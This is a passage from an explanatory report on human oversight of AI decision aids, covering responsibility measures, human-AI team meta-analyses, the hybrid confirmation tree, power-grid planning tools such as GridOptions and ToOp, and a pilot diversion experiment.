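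If a system raises an alarm in half of all cases and the operator follows it 80 per cent of the time, after alarms and all-clears alike, the operator also acts in half of all cases. The entropy of the operator's action, H(X), is then one bit. Once the system's output is known, the action still has an 80–20 split, so its entropy is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. Dividing this by one bit gives the operator a 0.72 share of responsibility. The share falls to 0.29 if the operator follows the system 95 per cent of the time, and to 0.08 at 99 per cent.

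Douer and Meyer applied the model to weapons that need some human involvement before they fire. Because the calculated human share of responsibility was often low, they concluded that designers can't rely on a general policy of keeping a human "in the loop" to decide how to involve people.

### When a larger share makes decisions worse

Douer and Meyer then tested the model on 60 students in Tel Aviv, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and judged whether it came from a group of shorter ones (intact items) or longer ones (defects). The two groups overlapped, so length was an imperfect guide. A red or green light showed an automatic aid's classification of the item. Every student worked with a weaker aid, which classified 69 per cent of items correctly, and a stronger one, which classified 87 per cent correctly. Students gained a point for a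 correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defect.

The experimenters also varied how well the students could tell the two groups apart by changing how much the groups overlapped. They measured the skill of both student and aid as sensitivity, the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. Weak students and aids had a sensitivity of 1, and strong ones had 2.3. The predicted share in the table assumes that the student makes the best possible use of the aid.

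| Student | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

For three of the four pairs, the measured share was fairly close to the prediction. The exception was weak students with the strong aid. Under the model, they should nearly always follow the light, which leaves them a share of 12 per cent. They kept 46 per cent, and their joint sensitivity of 2.0 was below the aid's 2.3 alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the light. They could tell that this aid was the better of the two, but they overestimated their own ability compared with it.

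This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect responsibility by giving the operator a larger part. Douer and Meyer offer the operator's share as a measure of meaningful human control, but the students who took almost four times the recommended share made worse decisions because of it. Such decisions result in a few faulty parts in a factory, but in a control room, an operator's wish to contribute would harm other people.

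The pairs outdid both of their members only when student and aid were equally good. Two weak partners reached 1.1 together and two strong ones 2.6. In the mismatched pairs, the weaker partner dragged the result below what the stronger one should have managed alone. (The students' own sensitivity is the level that the task allowed, so some may have fallen short of it even without an aid.)

### What the measure misses

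The share can't distinguish independent agreement from blind deference. Two operators could use the same excellent system, one studying every case and reaching the system's answer each time on the evidence, the other pressing "accept" without reading. Both would score zero, because the system's output perfectly predicts their actions. But the careful operator can give reasons for each decision and would probably notice if the system began to fail, and these abilities make it fair to hold someone responsible. Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure a person's unique contribution, and a person who only duplicates the system adds nothing unique. That is fair as a statement about causes, averaged over cases in which the system is right, but it doesn't account for the careful operator's abilities.

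Random dissent raises the score. Suppose the operator who reads nothing decides one case in five by tossing a coin and accepts the recommendation in the rest. This operator follows the system 90 per cent of the time, and with balanced alarms the share rises from zero to 0.47, though control has not improved. The predicted version of the measure excludes such behaviour because it assumes a rational operator, but the measured version counts the coin tosses as a human contribution.

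Douer and Meyer acknowledge other limits. The model ignores time pressure and assumes that the system, the person and their surroundings don't change over time, and that the accuracy of the system and the person is known. It also averages over many decisions, so it can't divide responsibility for a single accident. Researchers have proposed other measures for that. The simple alarm version also fixes the possible actions. Its formula covers only accepting or rejecting an alarm, so it doesn't capture an operator changing the options, for example by proposing to combine the battery with the gas plant.

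A share close to zero is still a useful warning that the operator is either duplicating the system's work or not doing any. To find out which, an employer can check what the operator does when the system is wrong.

### Do people and AI systems do better together?

Human-AI combinations usually outperform people working alone, but on average they don't outperform the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. The combinations outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with the AI alone, and in these the combinations scored 0.35 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

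AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The studies also vary widely, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. Because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, many of the models in it are probably older than the ones people use now.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had already found the same pattern in 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. People and AI together beat people alone by 0.64 but fell 0.23 short of whichever of the two did better alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, so the shortfall is unlikely to come from one generation of technology.

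The earlier analysis also shows when combining helps. If people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people. If the AI was better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI. One set of experiments illustrates both outcomes, with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
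|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird-watchers could recognise many of the AI's mistakes, but the people reading hotel reviews did little better than chance at their task, so they had no way of knowing which of its answers to overrule.

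These results concern advice much more than joint decisions. In over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but far too uncertain to rely on. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was again associated with better results, both when compared with people alone and when compared with whichever of the person or AI did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in further experiments, because studies that divided the work may differ in other ways.

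### Less interaction can work better

If accept-or-reject advice works poorly, possible remedies include more conversation between the person and the system, or less contact between them. *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several arrangements in four medical studies. Clinicians looked for abnormalities in knee scans (14 radiologists), classified heart traces (44 participants), looked for spinal fractures in X-rays (16 orthopaedists) and assessed endoscopy videos (256 participants).

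In the traditional arrangement, clinicians saw the AI's advice together with the case. In another, they recorded a diagnosis first, then saw the advice and could revise their diagnosis. In a third, which Cabitza and colleagues call "displacement", clinicians never saw the advice. If the AI disagreed with the first clinician, a second clinician's independent diagnosis decided the case.

| Accuracy | Knee MRI | Heart traces | Spinal X-rays | Endoscopy |
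|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 76% | 54% | 79% | 77% |
| AI alone | 80% | 70% | 78% | 82% |
| Advice shown with the case | 84% | 82% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Clinician decides first, then sees advice | 77% | 66% | 88% | 80% |
| Second clinician breaks ties | 87% | 63% | 89% | 85% |

The tie-breaking arrangement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, although its clinicians had the least contact with the AI. Deciding first and then seeing the AI's advice often gave disappointing results. In the MRI study, radiologists agreed with the AI in 68 per cent of cases both before and after seeing its advice. Many of them seem to have stuck to their first answer, which was not a problem for a second person who had no first answer to defend.

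Tie-breaking fails on the heart traces because clinicians alone were right only 54 per cent of the time, so calling in a second one was little better than chance. Advice shown with the case raised accuracy to 82 per cent, well above that of the clinicians or the AI alone. Traditional advice also beat both in the MRI study, so advice doesn't always fall short, although it does on average.

There are reasons to be careful with the ranking. Cabitza and colleagues simulated the tie-breaking arrangement by drawing pairs of diagnoses that clinicians had already made, so nobody actually worked under it. They calculated its margin of error from the number of simulated draws, which understates the uncertainty of a result based on only 14 radiologists or 16 orthopaedists. In two of the three studies where the arrangement ranked first, they had no results for traditional advice to compare it with. It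 also takes more labour, since a second clinician must examine every disputed case.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, analysed the same design mathematically and tried it on other data. It is the strongest rival to a dialogue between operator and system, because it gets value from both without requiring them to understand each other. The procedure has three steps:

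1. A person and a machine each decide the case independently.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person decides, and that answer stands.

Let h be the chance that a person is right and m the chance that the machine is right. If their mistakes are unrelated, the tree gives the right answer with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h)

The first term covers cases where the first person and the machine are both right. In the second, the machine is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the machine and the second person are right.

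Suppose people are right 80 per cent of the time and the machine 85 per cent. The tree is right about 91 per cent of the time, better than the machine and slightly better than a majority vote of three people (90 per cent). It needs 1.3 people per case on average, while the vote needs 2.3 even if the third person votes only to break a tie. Now suppose people are right 70 per cent of the time and the machine 90 per cent. The tree is right 87 per cent of the time, far better than three people voting (78 per cent) but worse than the machine. The tree beats both the machine and the three-person vote only when people and machine are about equally good, as the students and their aids were.

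Correlated mistakes narrow the range further. If the same blurred image misleads both the person and the machine, they agree on the wrong answer and no second person reviews the case. Berger and colleagues reanalysed six sets of existing decisions, on skin cancer (two sets), deepfake videos, geopolitical forecasts (two sets) and whether defendants would be rearrested. In all six, the tree did better than a three-person majority, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but worse than the machine alone. It used 28 to 44 per cent fewer human judgements than the three-person majority.

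The tree also lets an organisation set the machine's threshold to reduce the mistakes it most wants to avoid. A cancer clinic might set it so that the machine readily classifies tumours as malignant, and a case counts as benign only if two people say so. Whoever sets the threshold is then partly responsible for the resulting errors.

Berger and colleagues say that the tree "inherently guarantees human agency and accountability", because at least one person has chosen every final answer. Unlike an approval button, the tree requires the first person to examine the case without knowing the machine's answer, so that person has some situation awareness and some reasons. Nobody can just approve the machine's answer without scrutiny. An investigator can also see afterwards who judged what.

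The guarantee doesn't prevent a decision made without a crucial fact. In the original control room example, the operator had heard by telephone that a crew was inside the substation. Under the tree, that operator votes against switching and the system votes for it. A second operator, who took no such call, looks at the same screens and votes for switching. A human has now approved switching, as the tree's rule requires, while the crew is still inside. Keeping the judges separate stops one judge's mistakes from spreading to another, but it also stops the second operator from learning about the crew.

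In that case, the first operator knew enough to answer for the decision but was outvoted, and the second had the final say without knowing what the dispute was about. The tree ensures that every decision has a human author, but not that this person understood the objection. It also offers only fixed answers, so nobody can use it to suggest running on the battery until the gas plant starts up. Berger and colleagues expect the tree to extend to open-ended problems, but they tested it only on yes-or-no decisions. It also requires a second qualified person to be available before the deadline, and a night shift may not have one.

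Both parties could combine independence with discussion by recording their judgements first and exchanging reasons only if they disagree. Cabitza and colleagues mention a version in which the two clinicians discuss a disputed case, though they didn't test it. The tree without discussion may well be the better choice for reading scans, where everyone has the same image and there are only two possible answers, but the parties have to talk when one of them knows something the others don't.

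### The case for deference

A critic may say that all these arrangements protect human pride, and that people should follow a system that makes better decisions than they do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that where the AI is already stronger at a decision, human involvement has repeatedly made the results worse unless someone designed the collaboration deliberately. The results for the weak students with the strong aid, the readers of hotel reviews and all six tests of the confirmation tree support this conclusion. Bad decisions also usually hurt people other than the operators. A repair worker, for example, presumably cares more about staying safe than about having a well-informed operator to hold responsible.

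*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a workplace where deferring to the alarm looks like the right policy. In an Israeli dairy, a sensor alerts the control room when a milk tank is empty, and the operator then presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. About once a month, across 30 tanks, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty. Each tank has nearly five genuine alarms a day, so an alarm is right 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimate that they remember correctly which tanks are full about 90 per cent of the time.

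Even if the operator believes that the tank is full, the chance that it is full is only about 0.2 per cent. Going to look takes 15 minutes and costs 750 shekels in lost production, while flushing a full tank costs 5,040. The expected cost is therefore about 11 shekels for trusting the alarm and about 748 for checking it. The operator should obey every alarm, so the human share of responsibility is zero by the entropy measure.

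Douer and colleagues then told five people at the dairy a story in which an operator obeys a false alarm and ruins a tank that the shift supervisor had filled half an hour earlier. A control-room operator thought that the person in the story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five people are too few to generalise from, but the example shows how an operator can follow the best available policy and still be blamed.

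The supervisor complained that the operator should have asked him. The calculation leaves out that option, allowing the operator only to obey an alarm or climb the tank. Asking the person who had just filled the tank would have taken seconds, and a full tank lasts about four hours. But with some 144 alarms a day, nobody could phone about each one. Obeying was the best policy only because there was no easier way to check. The control system could provide one by comparing every alarm with the time of the last refill and warning the operator when the two don't fit.

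Many experiments in which the AI performs best also restrict what people can do. People judging hotel reviews couldn't telephone the hotel. They had to choose from a fixed set of answers and had little information that the AI lacked, and the researchers knew the right answer in advance. These conditions make the comparison easier to interpret, but they remove much of what an operator can contribute. The grid system might choose better than the operator on 99 evenings out of 100 and still lack data on the crew that the operator could supply.

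Deferring to a better system also assumes that the system is set to the operator's priorities. In one case from Douer and Meyer's model, a strong aid was set to catch nearly every defect, but it also called 65 per cent of intact items defective. The aid could still tell good items from bad as well as before, yet the model's recommended share for a weak human rose from 12 to 73 per cent because the aid's threshold no longer matched the human's costs. An operator would need similar independence from a grid system that gives too much weight to low cost, however well it predicts the flow of power.

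People may also get better at using a system than short experiments suggest. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study gave participants 30 trials in one session, without practice, and never told them whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger partner alone (0.12), and without it they did slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

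The contrast was sharper where the AI explained its answers. When people also received feedback, the estimate was 0.30, though still uncertain. Without feedback, it was clearly negative, at −0.31. A plausible reason is that people can learn which explanations to believe only if they find out how the cases ended. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about them may account for the difference. Control rooms don't automatically provide good feedback, because an operator who rejects a recommendation rarely learns what would have happened if they had accepted it.

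These replies weaken the case for deferring everywhere, but they don't establish that dialogue beats a strong system working alone, which few experiments have tested. Berger and colleagues, defending the confirmation tree, point out that European rules and professional guidance often require a human in the loop, that people prefer human judgement in grave matters, and that even advanced systems fail unexpectedly. Unexpected failures are a reason to want a competent check. The rules and the preference for human judgement explain why organisations keep a person in place, but they don't make that person's contribution useful.

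Deference is therefore the right policy for some decisions. The strongest candidates are frequent, well-tested decisions in which the system shares the operator's aims and the operator has no extra information and no practical way to get any. An approval button is the worst arrangement available in those cases. Overruling the system makes decisions worse, and always pressing "accept" only makes it look as though someone checked. An organisation that wants deference should adopt it openly and name the people who chose the policy and must answer for its failures. If the dairy wants its operators to flush a tank at every alarm, its managers should put that in writing and accept the loss when the tank turns out to be full.

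## What does what-if exploration give the operator?

Deferring to the system makes sense when the operator has no extra information and no practical way to get any. Operators can often get more information through what-if exploration in a good simulator, which lets them test their own ideas as well as the system's.

Grid engineers already explore what-if scenarios by hand, moving between several programs, according to *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026). The paper proposes an AI agent that would operate these programs for the engineer and try more options than a person has time for.

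### How a simulation compares options

An exploration tool for a power grid works in five steps:

1. It copies the present state of the grid into a simulator: which lines and power plants are running, how the substations connect them, and how much power customers are using.
2. The operator changes an action, such as discharging the battery, or an assumption, such as how long the storm will last.
3. The simulator calculates the flow on every line over the coming hours, and repeats this for several forecasts of weather and demand.
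4. It checks the flows against the limits of the equipment, first with everything working (engineers call this N-0) and then with each single element lost in turn (N-1).
5. It displays the options side by side so that the operator can see where they differ.

The N-1 check matters because a grid can be within its limits now and still be one failure away from an overload. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) reduce it to one number. For a grid layout g at hour t, the worst loading is

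L(g, t) = max |f(b, o)| / F(b), over all lines b and all single failures o

Here f(b, o) is the flow on line b after failure o, and F(b) is the most that the line can carry. If L is above 100 per cent, at least one single failure would overload a line. The day's score is the highest hourly value of L.

The example of the overloaded line, with invented figures, shows why the operator needs to change assumptions as well as actions. The line needs relief from 18:00. Redispatch costs €20,000 an hour and using the battery costs €1,000. Switching is free, but the operator can't undo it until the storm passes, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the storm will cut the town's only remaining line. A blackout there would cost €1 million, so switching has an expected cost of €10,000.

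| Remedy | Highest loading, everything working | Highest loading after one more failure | Cost if the overload ends at 20:00 | Cost if it ends at 18:24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | 86% | 97% | €10,000 | €10,000 |
| Redispatch | 88% | 98% | €40,000 | €8,000 |
| Battery, while it lasts | 90% | 99% | Fails: overload returns at about 18:30 | €1,000 |

If the overload lasts until 20:00, switching is the best remedy, redispatch comes second and the battery fails. If it ends at 18:24, the order reverses. An operator who saw only a ranking based on the first forecast would not know that the ranking depends on how long the overload lasts.

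By comparing the two forecasts, the operator can also find another plan. The operator could start the battery at 17:59 and run it until 18:29. The gas plant needs 12 minutes, so the decision about redispatch could wait until 18:17, when there should be a newer forecast. This plan would cost €1,000 if the overload ended early and about €31,000 if it lasted until 20:00, less than immediate redispatch in both cases. Switching would still be cheaper for a long overload, but the repair crew rules it out. The plan's drawback is that it uses up the battery, which then can't help if something else fails.

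### Three questions that begin with "what if"

An operator can ask what an action would do to the world, what would have changed the AI system's output, or what the system would do in another situation. Answering these questions requires different models, even though the questions sound alike.

"What happens to the line if I use the battery?" is a question about how the grid behaves, so the operator can answer it with a grid simulator, without involving the AI system.

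An operator who asks "What would have made you rank something else first?" is asking about the AI system, and researchers call the answer a counterfactual explanation. With the invented figures, a system that picks the cheapest workable remedy would stop choosing switching if the overload lasted less than about half an hour. This explanation describes the ranking correctly, but it doesn't mean a short overload is likely. The explanation can also leave out what matters most, since a system with no data on repair crews can't name the crew as something that would change its answer.

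An operator may ask about the system's future behaviour, for example, "What will you do if the gas plant fails at 18:30?" The operator most needs an answer when the system can act without approval. Engineers can find out by running the system in the simulator from the imagined failure, although a system that keeps learning may behave differently by the time a real failure happens.

Operators sometimes test a system's predictions on real equipment instead of in a simulator. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of a plant operator who receives an alert to replace a pump. She keeps a spare ready and deliberately waits to see whether the pump fails, so that she can learn more about how reliable the alerts are. This is reasonable when a failure is cheap and easy to repair. A grid operator can't let a line disconnect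 to see whether the forecast was right, and has to rely on the simulator.

### When the simulator makes the same mistake

Engineers often train AI systems for power grids by trial and reward in a simulator, so the systems can learn the simulator's errors. If a simulator is set up with a battery that lasts 30 minutes, but the actual battery lasts 20, the system learns to rely on it for 30. An operator who checks the recommendation in the same simulator sees it succeed and becomes more confident, even though the check provides no new evidence.

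Systems that search for options can go wrong in a similar way. Many save time with the "DC" approximation, which ignores losses and voltage differences and treats power flow as a set of linear equations. The full "AC" calculation is more accurate but far slower. *Which Model Belongs in the Loop?* (Bannmüller, Arowolo and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of scoring grid layouts during a search for one that would make redispatch cheaper. It used 50 congested situations on a standard 118-node test grid.

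Two of the methods scored a layout by the overload that remained if every power plant kept to its original schedule. With the DC approximation, the layout that scored best often made redispatch more expensive than leaving the grid alone. With the AC calculation, the search found nothing better than the original layout in 199 of 200 runs. The other two methods scored each layout by the cost of its cheapest redispatch and did much better, even with the DC approximation. The main mistake was therefore in what the score measured, which the more accurate AC calculation could not correct.

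Bannmüller and colleagues also checked how often each method ranked pairs of layouts correctly. The AC overload score did far worse on the layouts its own search visited than on a shared reference set. A search can favor options that its model overrates, so a simulator's accuracy on typical cases may not carry over to the options a system recommends. The experiments used test grids and covered only N-0, but the result gives operators a reason to test the simulator on the options the system proposes.

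A second, more detailed simulator can catch errors in the first one's physics, but not errors in a forecast that both use or facts missing from both. Neither simulator would reveal the repair crew, because switching the substation is electrically sound whether or not anyone is inside. Operators therefore still have to know what the simulators leave out. *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids* (2026), which draws on interviews with European grid operators, lists voltage stability and operational practicality among the requirements that research on grid layouts has not considered enough.

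### Where the options come from

The overloaded line had three obvious remedies, but a real grid has too many for anyone to list. Inside a substation, lines connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening a coupler splits the substation in two and sends power along different routes. Groeneveld and colleagues studied one congested day on part of the Dutch grid run by TenneT, which also operates in Germany. Each hour had between about 20,000 and 39,000 available layouts, which makes more than 10¹⁰⁰ possible plans for the day.

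Groeneveld and colleagues scored plans on four things that matter to operators: the worst N-1 loading, the number of open couplers, the number of layout changes, and the hours spent away from the normal layout. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan is at least as good on all four and better on at least one. They found a way to calculate every Pareto-optimal plan within set limits on open couplers and layout changes. The 163.8 million plans they found had only 83 different combinations of scores. The search took under three minutes once the power flows were known.

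They then tried evolutionary search, a common method that repeatedly alters and recombines plans and keeps the better ones. The best version found 9 of the 83 combinations. No version found a plan that kept every line within its limits after any single failure, although the exact method found some that needed only one change of layout all day. An operator who saw only the evolutionary results might conclude that switching couldn't solve the problem and pay for redispatch instead.

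The comparison covers one day, uses the DC approximation and treats the forecast as certain. Still, it supports the objection that whoever selects the options steers the choice, and shows that this can happen unintentionally.

Quality-diversity optimisation is one way to produce a more useful selection. It looks for good options that differ in kind, instead of the single best option or several near-copies of it. ToOp, a tool that the grid operators Elia in Belgium and 50Hertz in Germany are testing, uses a version called MAP-Elites. In the set-up that Bannmüller and colleagues tested, the algorithm sorts layouts into 225 boxes by how many substations they split (0 to 4) and how many switching steps they need (0 to 44). It repeatedly takes layouts from the boxes, changes them at random and scores the results. A new layout goes into its matching box if the box is empty or if it scores higher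 than the layout already there. At the end, the operator can compare the best layout that needs very little switching with the best that needs more.

Variety also offers some protection when the score ranks layouts poorly. When the top-scoring layout in Bannmüller and colleagues' tests made redispatch more expensive, another box often held one that made it cheaper. But on a larger grid with 793 nodes, the overload scores produced no layout in any box that saved money.

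### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions, the tool already installed in TenneT's control room, applies the same idea to plans for a whole day. Operators use it on the evening before, when they check whether the next day's power flows will be safe. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues (2024), in *GridOptions Tool*, describe a first version that covers nine substations in part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. The full method has six steps:

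1. Calculate the flows for every permitted layout in every hour, at N-0 and N-1, using the DC approximation.
2. Discard unsafe layouts and keep those that stay safe for the longest stretches, making sure that every hour has some.
3. Link the remaining layouts into possible plans for the day. Each step in a plan has a cost that combines line loading, the number of open couplers and the amount of switching.
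4. Find the cheapest plans, then repeat this many times with different weights on those costs.
5. Group the plans by the substations they use, and pick from each group the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few with the fewest changes. This leaves 20 to 30 plans.
6. Recalculate these plans with the full AC method, in the same simulator that the control room uses for its other work.

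The fifth step makes the plans diverse. Without it, the operator might see 30 plans that all depend on the same substation, and would have no alternative if that substation were unavailable.

The operator first sees how the normal layout would perform hour by hour, with yellow and red marking high loadings. They can then add alternative plans, compare them, look up which failures would overload which lines, and open a drawing of the switches to change.

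In the first deployment, TenneT gave operators a fixed shortlist of plans, to be updated about once a month after discussion with them. The full calculation took too long to produce new plans every day, and operators would have had to study unfamiliar plans each evening before they could safely use them. Each day, the tool calculates how the plans on the list would perform under the new forecast. This is a reasonable compromise, but the people who draw up the list have already made part of the operator's decision.

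Viebahn and colleagues calculate that fairly simple plans could often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent. They report that the tool's plans clearly improved on those operators usually considered, but they don't report how often operators adopted a plan or how much money it saved.

A better tool may offer a smaller gain over skilled planners than over doing nothing. *Investigating Network Topology Optimization in the German Transmission Grid* used real planning data and found that better layouts could in theory cut the quantity being minimised by up to 50.7 per cent. German planners' existing methods already achieved about 70 per cent of that reduction, which leaves roughly 15 percentage points for a better tool to gain.

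TenneT has also tested whether operators can use GridOptions. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) worked with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator went through 11 small tasks in the control room. Nobody failed a task, and four of them needed no help. Trust averaged a moderate 69 out of 100. Three operators also rated the tool after using it freely, giving it 92 out of 100 for usability and reporting almost no workload. However, the researchers had picked two of the three for their excellent results in the first round. None of the tests included a case where the tool's plans were poor, so the results don't show whether operators would notice one.

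### Why GridOptions is not joint decision making

The developers of GridOptions class it as full human control with AI assistance, and the evaluation helps explain why. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues divided an operator's work with the tool into 20 steps. Only one of the operator's actions, choosing the day and forecast, affected what the tool calculated or displayed afterwards. The others opened different views of existing results. An operator can compare the plans on the menu but can't ask what would happen if one of them used a different substation.

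Leyli-abadi and colleagues identify this as a gap and suggest letting operators enter their own remedies and compare them with the tool's. They want the present version to prove reliable, robust and explainable before TenneT moves further toward joint decision making. That caution is sensible for a control room, but letting operators test their own plans wouldn't require giving the system any more authority.

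Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a master's thesis at TenneT, took up the question of how to move from assistance to joint decisions. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) developed the designs further in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, after two sessions in which operators explained their reasoning aloud. They propose a different kind of exploration for each stage:

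- **The day before**, forecasts disagree. The operator asks for plans under two of them, then has the system test each plan against the other forecast to find one that works in both.
- **During the day**, the operator picks a promising change to one substation, fixes it in place and asks the system to search for a second change that deals with the remaining overload. They repeat this until they have a plan with several stages.
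- **In real time**, after an unexpected failure, the operator limits the search to one region and to less than five minutes, and chooses from the results.

In each case, the operator's ideas change what the system searches for, and the operator uses the results to decide what to try next. This matches the railway account of exploration and validation much more closely than a fixed menu does. But it exists only as designs and a prototype screen so far, and Koster and colleagues haven't tested whether it leads to better decisions.

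By September 2025, the wider AI4REALNET project had also built visual what-if tools and prepared its simulators for tests with people, according to its report on CORDIS. The project defined 12 test scenarios and 62 performance measures, but the report includes no results from operators.

The time available also limits how much an operator can explore. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes the time limits for ToOp, a tool that searches for grid layouts. Planners in Germany spend about 45 minutes choosing layouts by hand, and those in Belgium aim for less than 30. ToOp must deliver its options within 15 minutes to leave people time to review them. To do this, it tests tens of thousands of layouts per second with the DC approximation and checks only a selection with AC. It doesn't check short circuits or dynamic stability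 (whether the grid settles down after a sudden disturbance), so operators have to run those studies themselves if they think them necessary, which adds to their review.

For the overloaded line, the operator has to start and finish exploring between 17:40 and the last time to decide. The operator could test likely failures before the storm arrives, and would then only have to check that the chosen plan still fits the situation.

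### The pilot diversion experiment

The best evidence on this kind of preparation comes from aviation. When a flight can't land where it planned to, the pilots must choose another airport. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested different ways of supporting that choice with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tool:

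- **Information only:** once an emergency began, a table listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel.
- **Recommendations:** the tool also ranked the airports and recommended up to three of them.
- **Continuous support:** the table was available throughout the flight, with possible problems highlighted in yellow or red, but the tool never recommended an airport.
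- **Both:** continuous support during normal flight, then recommendations in an emergency.

Continuous support helped pilots do their own what-if thinking, such as deciding where they would go if someone suddenly fell ill, but it didn't simulate diversions. To generate the recommendations, the researchers used a scoring formula they had tuned by hand in place of a trained AI system.

Every pilot faced the same three problems in the same order. After an engine failure near Geneva, 30 of the 32 chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and Europe, 31 chose Casablanca. In the third problem, which tested for over-reliance, Hamburg airport closed and the tool recommended Hanover. The tool had no data on traffic, so this seemingly sensible recommendation did not account for the many other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. Zhang and colleagues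 counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without considering that traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average decision time after the engine failure, compared with information only |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds faster |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds faster |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds faster |

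Recommendations made pilots more likely to overlook the traffic than information alone did. Pilots also didn't decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support, apparently because they had to work out whether the recommendation was right. In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the difference was only marginally significant. Many of them had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their plan. The Hamburg case wasn't urgent, and the four groups took about equally long to decide.

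The numbers are too small to establish that continuous support reduces over-reliance. Continuous support and recommendations differed by two pilots, and only the increase from one pilot to six was statistically significant. All the evidence on over-reliance comes from one problem, which the researchers designed so that the tool would be wrong. The pilots also worked alone, whereas airliners normally have two pilots, and a colleague might have mentioned the traffic.

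The version with no AI did best in the Hamburg case, where even highlights could mislead pilots. Berlin was a good alternative, but its runway was slightly wet and the tool marked this in red. Pilots who saw only the plain information called the wet runway harmless or didn't mention it. Several who saw the red mark also thought the wet runway was harmless, but they found the mark hard to ignore and looked more closely at Hanover. A tool can therefore steer a choice without recommending anything, so the designer of a what-if display has to decide carefully which differences need a warning colour.

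The experiment also shows how people can use exploration to support a choice they have already made. Pilots could edit the criteria behind the recommendations. Some, surprised that their favourite airport wasn't on the list, relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant until it appeared, and took this as confirmation. They had learned what would change the tool's output, but this was little evidence that the airport was a good choice. One pilot couldn't get his favourite recommended whatever he changed, which made him reconsider.

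An exploration tool can make this one-sided testing harder. When the operator tries a plan, the tool could automatically run the strongest alternative beside it and include the forecast in which that plan does worst. In the overload case, an operator who favoured the battery and tested it only against a short overload would also see the battery run out at 18:29.

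## What must the system be able to answer when the operator asks?

A simulator can show the operator that the battery will run out at 18:29, but the operator has to ask the AI system why it ranked switching first and whether it has checked for people in the substation, which it has no way of doing.

To answer truthfully, the system needs different information for different questions. It needs a measurement to answer "How heavily loaded is the line?" and the plan it will actually carry out to answer "What will you do next?" The table sorts operator queries by the information they require, using invented figures for the overloaded line.

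| The operator wants to know | A true answer needs | Example question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about the situation | Current data, with their source and time | How heavily loaded is the line? | 112 per cent of its rating, from the line's own sensor at 17:41 |
| Why this option and not that one | A comparison in the terms that really decided the ranking | Why switching and not redispatch? | Switching has an expected cost of €10,000, against €40,000 for redispatch if the overload lasts until 20:00. If it ended at 18:24, redispatch would cost €8,000 and rank above switching |
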